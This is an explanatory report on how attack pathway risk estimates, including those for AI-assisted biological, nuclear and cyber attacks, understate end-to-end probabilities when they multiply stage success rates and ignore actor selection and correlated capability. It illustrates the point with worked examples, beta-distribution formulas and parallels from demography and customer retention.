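# Correlated stage success and actor selection in attack pathway estimates

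## Attack stages, their probabilities and why they may be linked

An attack pathway estimate assigns a probability to an attack that has seldom or never happened. The analyst divides the attack into *stages*, the steps an attacker must complete for it to succeed, and gives each a probability of success. For a plot with a biological weapon, the stages might be planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work, release and avoiding detection. The analyst then combines these probabilities into the *end-to-end probability*, the chance that an actor passes every stage. Governments have used such estimates for terrorism since at least 2006, and researchers now use them to estimate how much AI systems might add to the risk.

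Analysts usually combine the probabilities by multiplying them. But the same person, with the same skill, money and patience, has to get through all the stages, so people who pass one stage are more likely than average to pass the next. Multiplying average pass rates can therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Why analysts divide rare attacks

An insurer can estimate the risk of burglary without dividing it into stages, by counting past burglaries, but there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of successful ones in the modern era at effectively zero. Analysts therefore can't use a record of attacks to correct a bad estimate, and the number at each stage remains a structured expert opinion. For cybercrime, they can check their figures against breach reports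 and against practice networks on which AI systems attempt whole attacks.

Dividing an attack into stages makes expert estimates easier to form and to dispute. Few experts could confidently say how likely a small group is to carry out an entire plot, but more can judge whether a science graduate could finish a given piece of laboratory work in three months, and an experiment can test that. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

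An attack can be divided into too many stages, since each one needs a probability that someone has to estimate. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism assessment that used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each choice or event from the start of a plot to the public response. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes in it and criticized models far more detailed than the data could support.

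For their nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, Murray and colleagues chose stages from the fourteen attacker objectives in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, keeping only those an attacker had to achieve for the attack to succeed. They sometimes left out defence evasion, or set its probability of success at 100 per cent, because the figures for other stages already allowed for it and they would have counted it twice.

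Some stages can also be passed by any of several routes. If an attacker can try two routes, with chances of success p and q, the usual formula for the chance of passing the stage is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives 75 per cent for two routes at 50 per cent each. This formula assumes that success by one route is independent of success by the other. If exactly the same attackers would succeed by each route, the chance of passing is 50 per cent.

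### How studies of AI assistance supply the numbers

Some of the numbers come from expert judgement. Others come from experiments on *uplift*, the difference that access to AI makes to the same actors' success. Organizations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute focuses on harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI, when it uses the word, means gains between one model version and the next. Under these guidelines, a study should state the population, task and setting to which its result applies. For a staged attack, *stage uplift* is uplift at a single stage, and *end-to-end uplift* is uplift in the chance of passing all of them.

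*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes the common design, in which one group of participants works with AI tools while a control group has basic internet access. The control group can still get help from AI, because search engines now carry AI-generated text and participants can consult a chatbot after hours.

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory was stricter than most and blocked AI tools for its control group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five, with the most notable gap being 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, but no single difference was statistically significant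 in the full sample. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the result as signs of help at individual steps with no significant effect end to end, and as a snapshot of mid-2025. With only nine completions in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues put its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at about 36 per cent.

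Other studies cover other parts of the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without AI on computer-based tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot in which volunteers without AI mostly managed the protocol, which left little room for AI to make a difference.

None of these figures is yet an estimate of risk. Righetti (2025) starts from this gap in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Suppose a study finds that AI enables 10 per cent more science graduates to complete the laboratory stage. Working out how much likelier this makes a major epidemic requires probabilities for the other stages and a rule for combining the study's figure with them.

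### The chain rule and the independence assumption

Suppose that 200 people attempt stage A and 80 pass. The 80 go on to stage B, and 60 of them pass. The share who pass both stages is 60 out of 200, or 30 per cent. Multiplying 80/200 by 60/80 gives the same figure, because the 80 cancels. This is the chain rule of probability for two stages. For three stages it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

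Here "P(B given A)" means the probability of passing B among those who have passed A. The rule follows from counting alone, so it holds whether or not the stages are linked.

Now suppose that the 120 people who failed A also get a chance at stage B, and that 40 of them pass.

| | Pass B | Fail B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass A | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Fail A | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

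Half of the whole group can pass B. Multiplying that 50 per cent by the 40 per cent who pass A gives 20 per cent, or 40 people, but the actual count is 60. The shorter formula P(A) × P(B) × P(C) is guaranteed to be right only under the *independence assumption*, which is that success at one stage does not change the probability of success at another. If the stages in the table were independent, 40 of the 80 people who passed A would also have passed B, the same proportion as in the whole group.

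The two figures for stage B measure different things. The *average stage rate* is the share of all actors in a population who would pass a stage if all of them attempted it, which is 50 per cent for B. The *conditional stage rate* is the share who pass among actors who have passed every earlier stage, which is 75 per cent for B. The two rates are equal at the first stage because there are no earlier stages to pass. At later stages they can differ because of *actor selection*, the change in the mix of actors from stage to stage as weaker ones fail, give up or never begin.

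A study that sets ordinary volunteers the same task measures their average success rate at that stage. Many of them would not have completed the earlier stages of a real plot, but the researchers give them whatever those stages would have produced.

Actual trials do not always fit this distinction. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which suggests average rates. But they opened one later task only to participants who had succeeded at an earlier one. Their main analysis counts everyone in the denominator, including people who never reached the later task, so that task's success rate is closer to the share of participants who passed both tasks than to an average or conditional rate.

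To choose a sample size for the same trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 53, 58.5 and 42 per cent of the internet-only group would pass the three core tasks. Multiplying those rates gives a 13.0 per cent chance of passing all three. But they also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between the tasks at 53 and 42 per cent, so their estimate was 18.8 per cent. With that correlation, about 61 per cent of the people who passed the earlier of those two tasks would also pass the later one. These figures were guesses made before the trial. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and 6.6 per cent of the group completed all three.

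### Four reasons why stages may be linked

The most familiar reason stages may be linked is that actors differ in *shared capability*, the skill, resources and persistence that affect an actor's chances at several stages at once. A patient, well-funded group will do better than most at both laboratory work and the stages that follow. Anterola and colleagues say that a team that clears one laboratory stage is more likely to clear the next, since both draw on the same hands-on skill. Righetti similarly says that persistence raises an actor's chances both in the laboratory and in the practical work of carrying out a plot.

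Stages can also be linked because the output of one feeds the next, which would happen even if every actor were identical. Careful early work leaves better material for later stages. Murray and colleagues give an example from cyberattacks, where an intruder who has found one way of moving between machines can reuse it, making later moves more likely to succeed.

*Shared uncertainty* is the analyst's doubt about one fact that affects several stage probabilities at once. For instance, an analyst may not know how well a new AI model coaches beginners, and the answer would shift the estimates for both planning and laboratory work. Suppose there are two stages, and the chance of passing is either 20 per cent at both or 80 per cent at both, with even odds. The analyst's average for each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. But the end-to-end probability is either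 4 per cent or 64 per cent, which averages to 34 per cent.

The arithmetic would be the same for a population in which half the actors were weak and half strong, but the result would mean something different. In that mixed population about 34 per cent of actors would get through, whereas here the true figure is either 4 or 64 per cent and the analyst cannot tell which. Murray and colleagues allow for something like this when they combine expert opinions. Because one expert's estimates for different parts of an attack tend to be correlated, they take all the figures in each run of their simulation from a single expert.

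The remaining reason stages may be linked is that an outside cause can affect several of them. A police investigation, for example, may cut off a group's supplies and interrupt its laboratory work in the same week. Groups that avoid investigation pass more stages, even if they are no more capable than other groups.

In all these examples, the conditional rate is above the average rate, so multiplying averages gives too low an answer. A link between stages can also lower the conditional rate. Longer effort improves the work, but it also gives others more time to notice, and Righetti counts operating for several months without detection among the difficulties of such a plot. If the people who pass the laboratory stage are mostly those who took longest over it, they may reach the next stage more exposed than the average actor. Suppose that only 24 of the 80 people who passed stage A also passed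 B, while the average rate for B stayed at 50 per cent. The end-to-end figure would then be 12 per cent, and multiplying the averages would overstate it at 20. Persistence can both help and hurt an actor's chances within one plot, and the chain rule does not show which effect is larger.

The formula alone does not show which kind of rate has been multiplied. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and in both cases they define each probability as conditional on success at the earlier stages. For biological attacks, they also set separate probabilities for each level of actor, from novices to state programmes, so that the numbers account for the link between stages. For cyberattacks, they do not separate the actors, and they list ignoring correlation between stages as one of their simplifications. The dispute is over which probabilities to use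 at each stage and for which actors, not over the chain rule itself.

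## How shared skill changes the chance of passing every stage

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 actors each attempt an attack with three stages. One hundred are strong and pass each stage with probability 0.8, while the other 900 are weak and pass each with probability 0.1. No actor improves along the way, and an actor's luck at one stage doesn't affect their chance of passing the next.

If all 1,000 actors attempted the same stage, 80 strong actors and 90 weak ones would pass on average, so the average pass rate for a stage is 17 per cent. An analyst who assumes the stages are independent would calculate 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0049, or 4.9 successes among the 1,000.

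A strong actor passes all three stages with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and a weak one with probability 0.001. On average, the strong group therefore produces 51.2 successes and the weak group 0.9, for a total of 52.1. Multiplying the average rates underestimates this total by a factor of more than ten.

| | Strong | Weak | Total | Strong share | Pass rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
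| Start | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% | |
| After stage 1 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% | 17% |
| After stage 2 | 64 | 9 | 73 | 88% | 43% |
| After stage 3 | 51.2 | 0.9 | 52.1 | 98% | 71% |

The conditional stage rate climbs from 17 to 43 to 71 per cent because the mix of actors changes, while each actor's own chance of passing stays the same at every stage. A strong actor is eight times as likely as a weak one to pass a stage, so each stage multiplies the ratio of strong to weak actors by eight, from 1:9 at the start to 8:9, 64:9 and then 512:9.

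This population contains many actors who will almost certainly fail and a few who have about an even chance of succeeding. None of them has the average 17 per cent chance of passing a stage, so the 0.49 per cent that comes from multiplying the averages is not the end-to-end probability of any actor in the population.

The number of successes depends mostly on how many strong actors there are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were strong, the average stage rate would fall from 17 to 10.7 per cent, which looks like a modest change, but the expected number of successes would fall from 52.1 to 6.1. The average rate is a poor guide here because weak actors make up more than half of those who pass any single stage and almost none of those who pass all three. (For the same reason, the effect of AI help depends on which group it reaches.)

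The error also depends on how finely the analyst divides the plot. Suppose each of the three stages is split into two equal halves. A strong actor then passes each half with probability 0.894 and a weak one with probability 0.316, so their chances over both halves are still 0.8 and 0.1, and 52.1 actors still succeed. But the average pass rate for each half-stage is 37.4 per cent, and multiplying the six rates together gives an estimate of 2.7 successes, down from 4.9 with three stages. Finer stages may be easier for experts to judge, but they make this estimate less accurate under the independence assumption.

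### Averaging before multiplying

The same reasoning works for any number of groups. Let t stand for an actor's capability, and let p1(t), p2(t) and so on be the chances that an actor with capability t passes each stage. If luck at one stage has no bearing on luck at another, an actor with capability t passes all k stages with probability p1(t) × p2(t) × ... × pk(t). The end-to-end probability for the population is the average of that product over all the actors:

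average of [p1(t) × p2(t) × ... × pk(t)]

The independence assumption replaces this with a product of averages:

[average of p1(t)] × [average of p2(t)] × ... × [average of pk(t)]

Both calculations use the same chances, but the first multiplies them within each actor and then averages across actors, while the second averages across actors before multiplying. If t covers several traits, such as skill, money and patience, the first formula still holds, but the average is over every combination of traits in the population.

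For two stages, the gap between the two results is the *covariance* of p1 and p2, which measures how far they rise and fall together. It equals the average of p1(t) × p2(t) minus the product of the two averages. In the two-group example, 7.3 per cent of actors pass the first two stages and the product of the averages is 2.89 per cent, so the covariance is 0.0441. Dividing the covariance by the average pass rate at the first stage gives the amount by which selection raises the pass rate at the second. In the example, this increase is 0.0441 / 0.17, or about 26 percentage points, from 17 to 43 per cent.

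If greater capability never lowers an actor's chance of passing either stage, the covariance between the two chances cannot be negative. For any two actors, the more capable one then has at least as good a chance at both stages, so multiplying the difference in their chances at stage 1 by the difference at stage 2 never gives a negative number. The average of this product over all pairs of actors is twice the covariance, so the covariance is positive if any two actors differ at both stages. The same holds for longer chains, because the chance of passing several stages in a row also rises with capability when the chance of passing each stage does.

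The covariance is also zero if every actor has the same chance at a stage, perhaps because it depends on the weather. That stage lowers everyone's chance of passing every stage by the same proportion, so an analyst can safely multiply by its average rate. The covariance is zero, as well, when the stages require unrelated abilities. Suppose 100 actors are strong at planning and 100 are strong at laboratory work, but the good planners are no more likely than anyone else to be good in the laboratory. Actors differ as much at each stage as in the two-group example, but multiplying the averages still gives the right answer for those two stages. Large differences between actors matter only if the same actors tend to be better at several stages.

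The covariance between success rates at two stages is negative when the actors who do best at one stage do worse at the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actors are strong and pass an earlier stage with probability 0.8, while the other 900 are weak and pass it with probability 0.1. Suppose also that strong actors run larger operations that are easier to notice, so they avoid detection with probability 0.5, compared with 0.9 for weak actors. The average success rates are then 17 per cent for the earlier stage and 86 per cent for avoiding detection. Multiplying these averages gives 146 actors who pass both stages, but the expected number is 121, made up of 40 strong actors and 81 weak ones.

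These formulas cover shared capability only. Where the output of one stage feeds the next, the analyst needs a further term.

### A continuous range of capability

In most populations, skill varies gradually rather than dividing actors neatly into strong and weak. A common way to describe this variation is the *beta distribution*, a family of curves that show how a probability, such as an actor's chance of passing a stage, is spread between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape, and the average is a/(a + b). Actors differ widely when a and b are small and become more alike as both increase.

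Suppose each actor has a single chance p of passing any stage, and p varies across the population according to a beta distribution. The end-to-end probability for k stages is then the average of p^k, which has a simple form:

average of p^k = a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × ... × (a+k−1)/(a+b+k−1)

Each factor is the conditional rate at one stage. The formula works this way because, among actors who pass a stage, the chance of passing the next one still follows a beta distribution, with *a* larger by one and *b* unchanged. Each stage passed therefore shifts this distribution slightly towards stronger actors. *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited* (Fader, Hardie and colleagues, 2018) derives the same result for customers who renew a subscription, using the chance of dropping out instead of the chance of passing.

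The correlation between passing one stage and passing another, on the usual scale where 0 means no linear link and 1 means that the same actors pass both, is 1/(a + b + 1). Here are the results for four stages with an average rate of 25 per cent:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | All four | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical actors | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.39% | 0 |
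| Beta(5, 15) | 25% | 28.6% | 31.8% | 34.8% | 0.79% | 0.05 |
| Beta(0.5, 1.5) | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 70% | 5.5% | 0.33 |

In the Beta(0.5, 1.5) population, about 40 per cent of actors have less than a 10 per cent chance of passing each stage, and about 4 per cent have more than an 80 per cent chance. The end-to-end probability is 14 times the figure for identical actors. The Beta(5, 15) population is much more uniform, and roughly two-thirds of its actors have a chance between 16 and 34 per cent at each stage. Even so, its correlation of 0.05 makes the end-to-end probability twice the figure for identical actors.

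Such a small correlation has a large effect because it applies to every pair of stages. With these numbers, the chance of passing any two stages is 14 per cent higher than independence implies. Four stages contain six pairs, and six increases of 14 per cent add up to 86 per cent. The rest of the increase comes from links among three or four stages at once.

A study would need about 3,000 people to attempt both stages to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05 at the usual significance level. A null result from a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', which had 153 participants, can't rule out a correlation strong enough to double a four-stage estimate.

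The effect of a given correlation also depends on how hard the stages are. With a correlation of 0.05, four stages and an average pass rate of 90 per cent, the end-to-end probability is 67.6 per cent, against 65.6 per cent under independence, a difference too small for an expert panel to notice. With an average rate of 5 per cent, the end-to-end probability is 18 times the figure under independence. The effect is larger at low pass rates because the few actors who pass are an unusual group, whereas there is little selection when most actors pass.

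Subscription renewals offer a rough test of the formula on real people, since each renewal date is like a stage that some customers pass and others fail. *How to Project Customer Retention* (Fader and Hardie, 2007) reports data on one segment of an unnamed company's customers, scaled to a starting group of 1,000. Of these, 631 renewed after the first year, and 173 were still customers after twelve renewals. If the first year's renewal rate had applied every year, about 4 would have been left. Instead, the annual rate rose from 63 per cent in the first year to 95 per cent in the twelfth.

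Fader and Hardie assumed that each of these customers had a fixed yearly chance of renewing, which differed between customers. They fitted a beta distribution of these chances to the first seven years of data, and it predicted the number of customers left after twelve years to within 2 per cent. An exponential curve, which implies a constant overall renewal rate, gave a number 54 per cent too low when fitted to the same seven years. The beta model's success is encouraging, but analysts of rare attacks have no such records to fit.

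The beta formula also depends on the assumed distribution of success rates across actors, which the correlation between two stages does not determine. A beta distribution with the same average rate and between-stage correlation (0.31) as the two-group example gives the same number of actors passing two stages, 73 out of 1,000. For three stages, it gives 41, compared with 52 in the two-group example. The results differ because the two populations contain different numbers of very strong actors, who make up a larger share of those who pass as stages are added.

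### Limits that hold for any kind of link

An analyst who knows only the average pass rate at each stage can still put limits on the probability of passing every stage. Everyone who passes all the stages has passed the hardest one, so the end-to-end probability is at most the smallest stage rate. The lower limit comes from adding up the failure rates. If 10 per cent of actors fail each of four stages, then at most 40 per cent fail at least one, and at least 60 per cent pass them all. In general, the end-to-end probability is at least the sum of the stage rates minus (k − 1), where k is the number of stages, or zero if that result is negative. These limits are known as the Fréchet bounds.

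For three stages with an average pass rate of 17 per cent each, the number of actors out of 1,000 who pass every stage can be anywhere from 0 to 170. It reaches 170 if the same actors pass each stage. The lower limit rises from zero to 4.9, the result of multiplying the average rates, if the analyst also assumes that greater shared capability never hurts an actor's chances at any stage and that nothing else links the stages. The first assumption rules out trade-offs in which strong actors are easier to detect. The remaining range still covers a factor of 35, and where the answer lies within it cannot be determined from the average rates alone.

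The bounds are proportionally much tighter for easy stages. Four stages at 90 per cent give a range from 60 to 90 per cent, and assuming independence gives 65.6 per cent. Four stages at 25 per cent give a range from 0 to 25 per cent, and the independent figure, 0.39 per cent, is near the bottom. So for a long chain of difficult stages, an estimate that assumes independence can be far too low but only slightly too high in absolute terms.

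### Why rising pass rates do not prove selection

Demographers and other researchers worked out this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to attackers. According to *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, a 1954 study of labour turnover used a continuous distribution of differences between workers. The best-known version concerns death rates. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) constructed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty. Frail people tend to die earlier, which leaves a hardier group at each later age. The group's death rate therefore rises more slowly than any one member's risk of death, and Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age.

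In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) reduced the problem to two groups. Their example of released prisoners works like the table of strong and weak actors. The rate of reoffending falls with time since release. This would happen even if no former prisoner changed, provided some were reformed and others incorrigible. The incorrigible would reoffend early and leave the group under observation, so the falling rate alone doesn't show that former prisoners gradually settle down.

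Selection can even hide a change in the opposite direction. Vaupel and Yashin point out that finding a given amount of oil took more and more effort over the previous century. Geologists may still have been getting steadily better at their jobs, because the largest and most accessible fields tend to be found first, which could outweigh the growth in skill.

Rising pass rates across attack stages are hard to interpret because at least three explanations fit any such series. The rates of 17, 43 and 71 per cent in the two-group example could come from selection among unchanging actors, from identical actors who learned from each attempt, or from identical actors who learned nothing but faced easier stages as they went on. In all three cases, 170 of 1,000 actors pass the first stage, 73 pass the second and 52 pass the third.

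The explanations lead to different predictions only in situations that never occur in a real plot, such as starting all 1,000 actors at stage 3 with the earlier work done for them, or letting the 830 who failed stage 1 attempt stage 2 anyway.

| Explanation | All 1,000 start at stage 3 | The 830 who failed stage 1 attempt stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among unchanging actors | 17% pass | 12% pass |
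| Learning from every attempt | 17% pass | 43% pass |
| Easier later stages | 71% pass | 43% pass |

If the later stages really are easier and the actors are identical, 17, 43 and 71 per cent are the average stage rates, and multiplying them is correct. If selection explains the rising rates instead, the average rate at each stage is 17 per cent, and multiplying those averages gives the tenfold error.

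An analyst who ignores differences between customers can get the direction of learning wrong. In their 2018 paper, Fader and colleagues returned to a second segment of the same company's customers, whose renewal rate dipped in the second year and then rose. They first fitted a model in which all customers were alike but could become more or less loyal over time, and estimated that customers grew slightly more loyal. When they also let customers differ from one another, the model fitted the data better. In that model, each customer became less likely to renew over time, but the group's renewal rate later rose because the least loyal customers left.

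Pass rates can also fall from stage to stage while selection changes who remains, as they do in schooling. Mare (1977), in *Social Background and School Continuation Decisions*, divided American education into six transitions, from finishing elementary school to entering graduate study, and examined each one among the people who had completed the one before. In a 1973 survey of white men, 93 per cent made the first transition, and 50 per cent of those who reached the last one made it. The average family income of those still in education rose from $8,359 at school entry to $11,890 among college graduates, in 1967 dollars. In a separate survey of veterans, the variance of scores on a military aptitude test was 618.8 for all the men and 389.3 for those who had finished college, because students with low scores had tended to leave.

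Selection is visible in these figures only because Mare measured something about the students besides whether they passed. The pass rates alone, which fell from 93 to 50 per cent, would have given no sign of it. Vaupel and Yashin similarly advise suspecting hidden differences when the pattern in a group does not match what is known about individuals.

Even with good measurements, researchers have disagreed about what selection explains. Mare found that family background strongly predicted whether students stayed in education at the early transitions, but only weakly at the late ones. He argued that selection could produce this decline. More students from poorer families dropped out before college, so those who got that far were similar in average ability to students from richer families. Family background would then be a weaker predictor of who continued. Hauser and Andrew count Mare's analyses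 among the most influential work on social stratification in three decades.

In *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, Cameron and Heckman (1998) showed that the statistical model behind the finding implicitly treats students as short-sighted, and that its usual interpretation depends on arbitrary assumptions about the distribution of unmeasured differences. Their alternative model accounted for the same data with fewer parameters. *Waning Coefficients*, a later reanalysis of the 1973 survey, corrected for selective attrition and for changes in the spread of unmeasured influences. After these corrections, the declining pattern did not appear for father's social status or mother's years of schooling.

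Those researchers had records of tens of thousands of people, including family income, parents' schooling and, for some, test scores. But an analyst who sees a high pass rate at a late stage of an attack pathway usually has no measure of how capable the actors were before they began.

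## The case for multiplying stage probabilities as if they were independent

An analyst with no measure of the actors' capability can still multiply average stage success rates. The method needs one number per stage, and a reader who disputes a number can change it and easily recalculate the result. Fully modeling the dependence between stages would take far more numbers. Ten stages form 45 pairs, each with its own correlation, and even those 45 correlations would not determine the end-to-end probability. Hardly any data exist for estimating them, and a guessed correlation can hide the analyst's opinion where few readers will check.

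Righetti cites transparency as the reason for adjusting a later stage of a bioterrorism model by judgement instead of including a formal correlation. Bunn (2006) similarly argues in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that a model cannot remove uncertainty but can make its assumptions explicit.

These are good reasons to keep a model small. But the data that would justify a correlation of zero are missing too, and a reader who sees only the stage numbers may not notice that the analyst has chosen zero. An analyst can keep the calculation simple and still show the result for two or three assumed correlations, since the beta formula needs only one extra number.

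### Twenty barriers to a nuclear attack

*Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2010), a sceptical book about nuclear dangers, lists 20 barriers that a terrorist group would have to overcome to build and set off a bomb. Mueller first gave the group a 50 per cent chance at each barrier, which he considered heavily biased in its favour, and got odds of 1 in 1,048,576. With a one-in-three chance at each barrier, which he thought somewhat more realistic, the odds were 1 in 3,486,784,401. The arithmetic is correct, since these figures are 2 and 3 to the 20th power. Mueller offered the exercise as tentative, or perhaps simply illustrative.

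He writes that he tried to make the barriers "independent, or effectively independent", and he does not call their probabilities conditional. He says the barriers are related mainly in that they come one after another. For example, he sees recruiting a technical team as a separate task from equipping its workshop.

By the chain rule, Mueller's product would be exact if each 50 per cent were the chance of passing a barrier among groups that had passed all the earlier ones. But the last figure would then apply to groups that had already succeeded 19 times, and Mueller gives them the same odds as groups just starting out.

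Mueller concedes that there may be some "synergies" between barriers. As a check, he multiplies his estimate of 1 in 3.5 billion by a thousand, which gives 1 in 3.5 million. That adjustment may be too small if a few groups are much more capable than the rest. Suppose that one group in a hundred passes each barrier with probability 0.9, and that the others are weak enough to keep the average per barrier at one in three. A capable group then passes all 20 barriers with probability 0.12, so the end-to-end probability for the whole population is about 1 in 820, more than four million times Mueller's original estimate.

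Raising the average rate to 50 per cent barely changes this result, because the weaker groups contribute almost nothing either way. An estimate based on a generous average can therefore still be too low. Mueller may well be right that no terrorist group comes close to 90 per cent, but average rates do not provide the evidence about the best groups needed to support that claim.

### Barriers unrelated to skill, and sorting the actors

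Some barriers may have little to do with the attacker's ability. Whether a supplier checks its customers depends on the supplier's policy and the law, and officials can find a hidden laboratory by accident. Righetti mentions an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, that was discovered because of a building code violation. If such barriers stop strong and weak actors equally often, it is correct to multiply by the average success rate at each one.

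The assumption of equal treatment may fail even for supplier checks, though. Righetti gives people with doctorates in laboratory biology a higher chance of passing the practical stages, partly because they can more easily appear to be legitimate customers. The argument from luck is stronger. If success in the laboratory is mostly luck, Righetti notes, conditioning on it has little or no effect on the estimate for the next stage.

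Another defence is that analysts can sort actors into similar groups and multiply within each one. This works perfectly in the two-group example because the actors within each group are alike. In practice, analysts have to sort by something they can observe, such as qualifications. Suppose 80 of the 100 strong actors and 90 of the 900 weak ones have a relevant degree. Multiplying average rates separately for people with and without the degree gives 14.8 successes. This is much closer to the true figure of 52.1 than the 4.9 from the unsorted population, but it is still too low by a factor of 3.5.

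People with the same qualifications can differ greatly in persistence. Righetti surveyed biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters about science graduates attempting the laboratory stage. Their median answers implied that 63 per cent of the successes would come from people who kept trying for at least a year, although fewer than one in ten of those who started would last that long. Grouping people by education alone would leave these differences in persistence within the group.

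### Whether uncertainty about the stages matters more

A tenfold error may seem unimportant if the stage probabilities are little better than guesses. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found expert estimates of the annual probability of a nuclear terrorist attack ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two, though the lowest figure, Mueller's, is for a single attempt rather than a year. Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of this risk are misleading, and that models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree.

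Some of that range comes from the multiplication itself. Bunn's example gave a 29 per cent chance of an attack within a decade. According to Mueller, Bunn's model in effect gave terrorists a 30 per cent chance of passing the first five of the 20 barriers, 40 per cent for a middle block of eight and 70 per cent for the last five. Multiplying these gives 8.4 per cent. Mueller's 50 per cent at each of the same 18 barriers gives 1 in 262,144, about 22,000 times lower. Yet Bunn's figures work out at 79 to 93 per cent per barrier, so the two estimates for any one barrier differ by less than a factor of two.

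The defence is stronger for shorter chains of easier steps. Righetti made two rough checks by multiplying error rates borrowed from other kinds of work. In the first, Righetti assumed a 3 per cent chance of error, based on medical surgery, at each of 14 difficult steps in a laboratory procedure, which gives a 65 per cent chance of completing them all. Treating the steps as independent "biases the results down", as Righetti notes in a footnote. A surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average, so the chance of success at the eleventh should be higher.

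The bias here is small. With a correlation of 0.05 between steps, the beta formula raises the result from 65 to 72 per cent. The error rate matters much more. Righetti also tried an 11 per cent rate, taken from novices learning to perform ultrasounds, and the result fell to 20 per cent.

The second check assumed four practical challenges with a 30 per cent chance of failure at each, a standard figure for unfamiliar and complex tasks. Righetti gives the chance of succeeding at all four as about 25 per cent (more precisely, 24). A correlation of 0.05 would raise it to 27 per cent, and even a strong correlation of one-third would raise it to 42 per cent, which is less than double.

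An error rate also has to match the size of the step. Righetti divided the laboratory work into 14 sections, 100 actions or 1,000 smaller actions, and used different error rates for each division. For people with doctorates, the estimates ranged from 9 to 97 per cent. Righetti used several of these figures only as upper or lower limits, and the error rates came from activities as different as pipetting and flying gliders. But the surgical error rate of 3 per cent gave an estimate of 65 per cent when applied to each of 14 sections, and would have given 5 per cent if applied to each of 100 actions.

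### Why the error grows with the number of stages

Errors in separate stage estimates can partly cancel. Suppose an analyst's estimate for each of 16 stages is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, as often too high as too low, and the errors are unrelated. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5. If all 16 estimates are instead too low by a factor of 1.5, the product will be too low by a factor of about 660.

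Ignoring shared capability makes the figure for every stage after the first too low, so these errors don't cancel. The next table uses the beta formula for stages with an average rate of 50 per cent.

| Number of stages | Independent stages | Correlation of 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 21 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 205 | 5 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 1,284 | 26 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 5,961 | 176 |

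The same weak correlation hardly matters for five stages, but with 20 stages, assuming independence makes the estimate 176 times too low. Uncertainty about the stages may be larger than this, but a wide range around that estimate would still be centred too low.

Adding detail can therefore make an estimate worse, as splitting each stage in half did in the two-group example. The damage is greater if the analyst doesn't raise the pass rates for the smaller steps. Mueller points out that some of his 20 barriers could be divided into two or three. If he had split one into three and kept the odds at 50 per cent each, his estimate would have fallen by a factor of four with no change in the plot. (Some critics conclude that long chains mislead by their very form.)

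### Scoring instructions written by AI

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, apply the same multiplication to an AI model's instructions for making a weapon. They estimate each step's chance of success from results on the 20 most similar items in past data, multiply these chances together, and weight the result by the harm a successful attack might cause. The score is meant to resemble the expected number of casualties per incident.

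Kim and Potluri treat each step as a *Bernoulli trial*, an event that either succeeds or fails with a given probability, and multiply the step probabilities to get the expected chance of overall success. In general, this requires the steps to be independent, but they never state this assumption or list it among the method's limitations. The "Monte Carlo" part of the method simulates the attempt many times, but it adds no correlation between steps because the probabilities stay the same in every run.

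They report that a deviation of about 10 per cent in the step probabilities changes the score by only about 1 per cent. This result concerns a different simplification, using one average probability for steps that are not equally hard. It doesn't cover cases where success at one step makes success at another more likely. The error from averaging can also grow over a long procedure. If ten steps have a probability of 0.55 and ten have 0.45, treating all 20 as 0.5 makes the product about 11 per cent too high.

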